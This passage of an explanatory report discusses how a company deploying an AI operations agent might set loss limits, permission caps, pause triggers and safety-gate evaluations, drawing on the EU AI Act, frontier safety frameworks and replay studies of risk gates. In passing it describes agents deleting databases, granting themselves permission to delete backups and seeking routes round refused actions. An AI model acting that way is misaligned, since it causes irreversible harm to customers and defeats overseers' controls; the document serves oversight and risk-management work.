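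Anthropic described three benefits. It can direct AI towards especially useful work, and it reported that more than 10,000 scientists had used its scientific literature search tools over 28 days. It can make safety practices cheap enough for competitors to copy. It can also tell governments and the public what its models do, with more credibility than a company without leading models would have.

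A difference of $800,000 decided the operations company's social test. Anthropic, by contrast, gives neither a probability of catastrophe nor a value for the benefits, so a reader cannot check its finding.

Anthropic also acknowledged that it might be speeding up the whole industry, and said this effect was difficult to analyse. It could be the largest loss in the calculation, and it would fall on people who have no say in the decision. When the company repeated its finding in August, thezvi saw merit on both sides but objected that Anthropic "cannot be objective" about whether its own existence is worth the risk.

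The test may soon be harder to pass. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November Anthropic said it had met its threshold for AI that doubles the pace of AI progress, a judgement based on the models it expects to build and its overall rate of progress. On 30 November, the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

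In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay that announced the pause, Anthropic's chief executive argues that the risk of disaster from AI depends on how developers build it and how societies govern it (Amodei, 2026). He rejects the idea that the risk is fixed, like the odds of a dice roll. The pause shows that a leading developer can hold back a product without a law that binds its rivals. It is a weaker test of the claim that one developer stopping development alone would make the world less safe, because a company can pause general release and still train models and use them internally.

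## How should an organisation set its acceptable-loss thresholds?

An organisation needs a different limit for each kind of loss: an annual budget for failures it can repair, a cap on any single loss that could put it out of business, and a ban on actions that could do irreversible harm unless a safety case shows the harm is very unlikely. It has to choose the figures itself, because neither the law nor the main AI risk frameworks set an acceptable level of risk for an agent.

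### What the law and existing frameworks require

The EU AI Act comes closest to a legal test of acceptable risk. *Article 9* requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to reduce the residual risk, for each hazard and overall, until it is "judged to be acceptable". The provider must eliminate or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, and must test the system against metrics and probabilistic thresholds that it defined beforehand. The article doesn't specify what level is acceptable or who decides, so in practice the provider decides first. *Risk reasonableness and residual harm under the EU AI Act* proposes interpreting the test through ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable), precaution and proportionality, which would narrow the provider's discretion without setting a numerical threshold.

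The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out separate duties for deployers of high-risk systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. They must also monitor the system and keep its logs for at least six months. If a deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed endangers health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the provider or distributor and the authorities.

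As of December 2026, these duties do not yet apply, because a July 2026 amendment postponed them (reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. For systems already in service by the relevant date, the duties generally apply only if the design later changes significantly.

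The operations agent is probably not high-risk, because it manages ordinary businesses' computers. That could change if it ran safety equipment for a power grid. The company might then count as a provider too, since the definition in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 26* includes anyone who develops an AI system and puts it into service under their own name. Building an agent around a supplier's model could meet that definition.

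The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. Under the Future of Life Institute's text of the *Safety & Security Chapter*, developers that sign must describe and justify their criteria for accepting risk, use those criteria to decide whether to proceed, divide risks into tiers, and list the safeguards each tier would require. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considers the chapter far more demanding than current industry practice, but each developer still proposes its own acceptable level of risk. The drafters expected the chapter to apply to only about 5 to 15 developers.

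In the United States, NIST's voluntary AI risk framework explicitly does not prescribe a risk tolerance. However, NIST advises organisations to safely halt the development and deployment of a system when severe harm is occurring or catastrophic risks are present, until they can manage the risk.

AI developers have mostly not defined how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 developers' published frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. For setting a risk tolerance, Meta scored 22%, OpenAI 16% and xAI 13%, and almost all the others scored below 10%. None stated a tolerance that combined the severity of harm with its probability. No developer scored above 50% on halting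 development when safeguards fall short.

These scores measure documents, not behaviour, so a careful developer with a vague framework would score badly. They also predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite of its policy. The researchers work for SaferAI, which helped one of the 12 developers, G42, to write its framework. But outsiders can check most of the scores, because the study publishes the passages they are based on.

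OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written to meet the EU code and Californian law, is more specific about the size of the harm. Its definition of systemic risk includes a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. OpenAI promises not to deploy a model whose residual risk exceeds acceptable levels, but doesn't specify how likely harm of that size must be for the risk to be unacceptable. The operations company's severe failure does $350 million of harm, about a third of the $1 billion threshold, so a supplier's threshold of this kind may not protect its customers from bankruptcy.

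Setting an explicit limit is still worthwhile. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) argues that defining an unacceptable level of risk forces people to decide how much they will take, and that risk tiers provide definite points at which to add precautions.

### A graded scale from aviation

Aircraft regulators allow a failure to be common only if its effects are mild. American and European guidance for large passenger aircraft uses roughly this scale.

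| Severity | Typical effect | Highest probability for each failure, per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew | 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Much smaller safety margins, possibly injuries | 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Many deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | 1 in a billion |

The strictest figure comes from a rough division. Historically, serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours, and failures of aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. That suggested a target of one in 10 million flight hours for all system failures combined. Regulators assumed that about 100 different failures could each cause a catastrophe, so they limited each to one in a billion flight hours.

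The operations company has to divide its limit in the same way. Its board accepts a 0.1% chance a year of losing more than $10 million from any cause. The safety case for the improved agent is meant to show only that the chance of destroying customers' data is below 0.1%, which leaves no room for other disasters, such as publishing every customer's records. If the company identifies five such disasters in total and gives each an equal share, the limit for each is 0.02% a year. At the estimated 0.1 attempts a year to destroy data, the safeguards could fail in at most 0.2% of attempts without exceeding that limit. Supporting a claim that they meet this standard would take about 1,500 tests without a failure, instead of 300.

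A company shouldn't copy aviation's figures, since it could never verify a rate of one in a billion for an agent. But under the same guidance, no single failure may cause a catastrophe, however unlikely the failure is, and this rule requires no estimate. Ziosi and colleagues give a similar example of a safety goal that an organisation can set during planning, before analysing any risks. For the operations company, the rule would be that no single action by the agent can destroy every copy of a customer's data.

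### Three limits for the operations agent

The company's whole policy can fit in a small table.

| Kind of loss | Limit | Who signs | What enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recoverable | $500,000 a year | Head of operations | Updates go to three customers before the rest |
| Firm-threatening | $70 million from one event | Chief executive and finance director | Each of the agent's accounts can reach at most 100 customers |
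| Irreversible | No permission without a safety case | Board | Access rights, approvals and a second copy of the backups |

The board already accepts up to a 10% chance of losing more than $500,000 in a year, so $500,000 is a natural annual budget for recoverable failures. If the agent averages five such failures a year, each costing $60,000, losses would exceed the budget in about 7% of years. The head of operations can accept losses within this budget without asking anyone, but has to pause the agent and report to the board when it runs out.

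A single bad year should prompt an investigation, but it doesn't prove that the agent is a bad investment, because recoverable losses would have to average about $1.3 million a year before human staff became the better choice. The company should measure its loss budget in dollars rather than number of failures, so that one $300,000 outage uses as much of it as five ordinary outages.

To set a threshold for losses that threaten the firm, the company should start from what it could survive. Suppose it needs $30 million of its $50 million in assets to keep trading, and has an insurance policy that pays up to $50 million. It can then survive a loss of $70 million, of which it would pay $20 million itself. A severe failure would do $700,000 of harm to each customer affected, so the company must limit any single event to at most 100 of its 500 customers. It can do this by giving the agent five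 separate accounts, each with access to a different fifth of the customers.

The calculation has to include customers' losses, even those the company could avoid paying by going bankrupt. It should count insurance only if the policy would pay for losses caused by a misaligned agent. If the policy excludes failures of the underlying model, the cap falls to $20 million and each account can cover only 28 customers.

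Separate accounts limit the damage from one mistaken command, but the same model works in all five and may repeat the mistake in each. The company therefore also has to stagger risky work so that someone can see what happened in one account before the agent starts on the next.

The company lists the irreversible actions the agent could take, such as deleting the last copy of a customer's data, publishing private records, or shutting down a system that a hospital relies on. For each one, it either removes the agent's permission or requires a safety case that meets the limit. The safety case must not count revenue. The operations agent yields $600,000 a year more than the narrower one, but that does not justify accepting 300 tests when the limit requires 1,500. The company considers cost only when choosing between designs that both meet the limit.

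If nobody can estimate the probability well enough to write a convincing case, the company should remove the permission. It will sometimes lose a useful and harmless agent this way, but the rule is easier to justify when a narrower design can handle most of the tasks, as it can here.

The cap still matters for an agent with a good safety case, because the case may be wrong. If the agent destroys data despite the approvals and the second copy, limiting its access to 100 customers greatly reduces the harm to the company and its customers.

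### Who signs, and when

The bonuses of the people who approve the limit on irreversible losses should not depend on the agent's revenue. In the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed, the median score for having a dedicated executive risk officer was 0%, and seven of the 12 developers scored 0% on internal audit. A small company may not be able to afford either, but it can ask a non-executive director or an outside engineer to review the case before the board votes.

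Each approval should record the model version, the permissions, the expected number of tasks, an expiry date and the conditions that would make the approval invalid. OpenAI similarly documents the foreseeable conditions under which its justification for accepting a risk may no longer hold. It also decides at least every six months whether to update its risk report for its most capable models.

The company should set the rule for passing before it sees any test results. Suppose its safeguards fail in exactly 1% of attempts, when the limit is less than 1%. They have about a 5% chance of passing 300 tests in a row anyway. If the staff respond to each failed series with a cosmetic change and start again, they have about a 40% chance of getting a clean series within ten tries. A report of only that series would look the same as one from a company that passed on its first try.

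To prevent this, the company can write down how many tests it will run, what counts as a failure and what will happen after a failure, then give the document to the reviewer before testing starts. If a test fails, the staff have to explain the cause and fix it, and the reviewer has to see the results of every series of tests.

### From limits to permissions

A limit has little effect until it changes what the agent can do. The company's update rule, for example, requires the agent to install each update for three customers first and wait an hour before updating the rest. Without that rule, an agent that misread an update notice and took ten customers offline would cause a loss of $600,000, more than the annual budget. The rule reduces the loss from the same mistake to $180,000.

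For a more systematic approach, the company could use Singapore's Agentic Risk & Capability framework, which Khoo, Foo and Lee (2025) describe in *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities*. A team lists what its agent can do, such as running code or managing files, and looks up the risks of each capability in a register. It scores every risk from 1 to 5 for impact and likelihood, and applies controls to those that reach a chosen threshold. Some controls are compulsory, some are standard but adaptable, and others are only for high-risk systems. Finally, the team reviews the residual risk and adds measures if that risk is unacceptable.

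One example is an imaginary agent that builds web apps for people who can't program. Of 48 possible risks, 25 reach the threshold. The risk that the agent deletes a database scores 3 for impact, because the app runs only in a test environment, and 4 for likelihood, because real coding agents have done this. For an operations agent that works on customers' live systems, the same action would score 5 for impact.

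The framework handles rare disasters badly because a risk counts as relevant only if it reaches the thresholds for both impact and likelihood. The imaginary company sets both thresholds at 3. The operations agent's severe failure would score 5 for impact but only 1 for likelihood, so it would not count unless a compulsory control covered it. The operations company can fix this by treating every risk with an impact of 5 as relevant, whatever its likelihood.

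The review of residual risk is the most useful part for an agent with many permissions. Khoo and colleagues warn that two capabilities can together create a risk that neither creates alone. For example, an agent that can restore backups and edit access rights could give itself permission to delete the backups. A team that approves permissions one at a time would miss this, so someone has to review them all together.

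### What should stop the agent

The annual budget catches a gradual increase in failures, but a bad update can do a lot of damage before the budget runs out. The company can also pause the agent after five recoverable failures in a quarter. If the average is still five a year, fewer than 1% of quarters will reach this trigger. If an update makes failures five times as common, the agent has about a 75% chance of reaching it in the first quarter.

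A single attempt at an irreversible action should be enough to trigger a response, even if the safeguards block it. At the estimated rate of 0.1 attempts a year, there is about a 10% chance of at least one in any year, so one attempt may just be bad luck. But it is also probably the best evidence the company will get about its least certain estimate. If two attempts occur in a year, the company should withdraw the safety case and estimate the rate again, because that would have only a 0.5% chance of happening if the estimate were right.

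Some triggers are unrelated to the agent's behaviour. The company should pause the agent if its logging or monitoring fails, if a practice restoration shows that the second copy is corrupt, or if the developer discloses a serious incident involving the same model. If the insurer narrows the policy, the company has to recalculate the cap before the change takes effect.

Managers will find reasons not to pause the agent if doing so harms the business too much. The agent yields about $58,000 a week, and customers need their security updates whether or not it is running. The company therefore needs staff or simpler software that can take over urgent work, and someone on duty at all hours who can stop the agent without asking permission. It should rehearse stopping the agent and handing over the work, as it rehearses restoring backups.

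### When the agent changes

An approval covers a particular agent, but companies change their agents all the time. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *AGENT-RISK*, studied how much a company can learn about a proposed change from its existing logs. Their method has five steps:

1. declare the change, the highest acceptable rate of harm and the lowest acceptable rate of success
2. replay each logged run under the new rule until the point where the agent or its safeguards would have acted differently
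3. use the logged result if nothing differs, or a value declared beforehand if the new rule stops the run
4. for runs that would have continued differently, find similar logged cases, rerun them from a saved state, or calculate the best and worst possible results
5. approve the change, reject it, or state what further evidence would settle the question.

They tested this on an agent that carried out tasks in an isolated computer system. A second model scored the risk of each action, and a gate refused the riskiest ones but let the agent try again. Harm meant breaking one of the system's rules. The researchers had logs of 7,200 runs without a gate, and wanted to know which of two gates to approve. They required 95% confidence that harm would occur in no more than 25% of runs and that the agent would succeed in at least 37%.

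| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible rate of harm, from the logs alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Estimate after rerunning the blocked runs | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Rate in live runs | 28.8% | 16.5% |
| Decision | Reject | Approve |

The logs alone were not enough to decide either case, because they contained no examples of what the agent does after a refusal. Rerunning only the blocked runs led to the same decisions as live testing and, given the existing logs, took about half as many calls to the agent as a live test large enough to decide reliably. A simpler analysis that treated every refusal as the end of the run would have put Gate 1's rate of harm just under 25%, which would have led to its approval.

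The operations company would face the same problem if it started requiring approval for deletions. When a person refuses a deletion, the agent may give up, ask again or look for another way to free the space. The company's old logs contain no refusals, so it would have to save copies of its test system at the moment of refusal and see what the agent does next.

How much harm a company can rule out also depends on what its logs record. In another test, Zhao and colleagues could guarantee that a gate that stops the agent would keep harm below 6.4% when the logs recorded harm at every step. When the logs recorded only whether harm had occurred during the run, the lowest limit they could guarantee was 15.9%, because the logs didn't show whether the harm came before or after the stop. A company that wants to use its logs this way has to decide what to record long before it proposes a change.

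A new model is a much bigger change than a new gate. When the researchers gave a new model the same inputs as the old one, it reproduced none of 99 logged runs, whereas the old model reproduced all of them. The replay therefore could not show whether the new model was more dangerous. The operations company should treat its approval as expired when the model is updated. Its contract should require the supplier to announce the retirement of a version early enough for the company to test the next one.

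Some of the evidence still applies after a model update. An account without permission to delete backups still lacks it when a new model uses the account, though a more capable model may find a way round the restriction that the old one missed. The estimate of how often the agent attempts something destructive no longer applies. Evidence about recoverable failures is quick to collect again, since about 26 days of work without one would show that their rate is below break-even. Until then, the new version can work with fewer permissions.

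Small changes can matter too. When Zhao and colleagues mentioned the gate in the agent's instructions, the agent abandoned 181 of 400 runs, more than predicted from the logs. So a new permission, a new tool or a rewritten prompt should also trigger a review, even if the model stays the same.

These experiments used one family of fairly small open-weight models, and the agents were not trying to evade oversight. The harm was also far more common than one severe failure in 10 million tasks. The results support the method for comparing safeguards, but the company would need other evidence about very rare failures.

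### Do the numbers give false precision?

A critic could object that limits such as 0.02% a year make guesswork look precise. Reid and colleagues note that researchers often have no consensus on how to measure the failure rate of even a single agent. If nobody can tell a 0.02% risk from a 0.2% one, a rule that permits the first and forbids the second may only reward optimistic estimates.

This objection applies to the risk estimates but not to the limits. A limit is a decision, so it can be exact even when the risk is uncertain, just as a speed limit is exact although nobody knows precisely how much danger a little more speed adds. The mistake is to treat an uncertain estimate that falls just under the limit as showing that the actual risk does too.

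Requiring the pessimistic end of the range to meet the limit removes much of this problem. The improved agent met the original 0.1% limit only on the average estimate of how often its safeguards fail, so it would need more tests to pass under this rule. OpenAI applies a similar rule to its models' capabilities and has treated models as having crossed a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

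The company can also state more of its limits in terms of things it can count. It can check that no account reaches more than 100 customers and that nobody has given the agent permission to delete the second copy, whereas it can't measure whether the chance of a severe failure is 0.02%.

### Will business pressure move the thresholds?

A company can change a threshold that it sets for itself. Stelling and colleagues found that some developers had weakened their commitments without clear justification. They report that xAI's draft framework contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, the company released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft's thresholds in tests of cyber capabilities, and in August it published a final framework without those thresholds. Readers can't rule out that the release caused the change, though the order of events doesn't prove it.

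Some changes to the limits are reasonable, since a $500,000 budget may be too small if the operations company doubles in size. The company can review its limits once a year, on a date that doesn't depend on any product launch, and refuse to change them while a deployment decision or an investigation is open. It should give a written reason for each change. OpenAI promises to publish material changes to its framework, with justifications, within 30 days. A private company could send the same information to its customers and insurer.

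Without a contractual commitment to outsiders, a determined board can always overrule its own policy. Telling outsiders about the policy makes changing it embarrassing, and a contract can also make it expensive. The operations company could promise its customers that no agent will have the power to delete every copy of their data, and let them leave without penalty if it breaks the promise. The insurer could make the same restriction a condition of cover. A manager who wants to relax the limit would then have to persuade people who gain nothing from the agent's extra revenue.

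Even if the threshold stays fixed, pressure can also change the estimate. An analyst who knows that the agent needs a failure rate below 0.2% to pass may find reasons to choose 0.19%. METR had a similar concern about Anthropic's staff survey. The operations company can reduce this risk by collecting estimates before anyone calculates the failure rate the agent needs to pass, and by keeping the original answers alongside any revisions.
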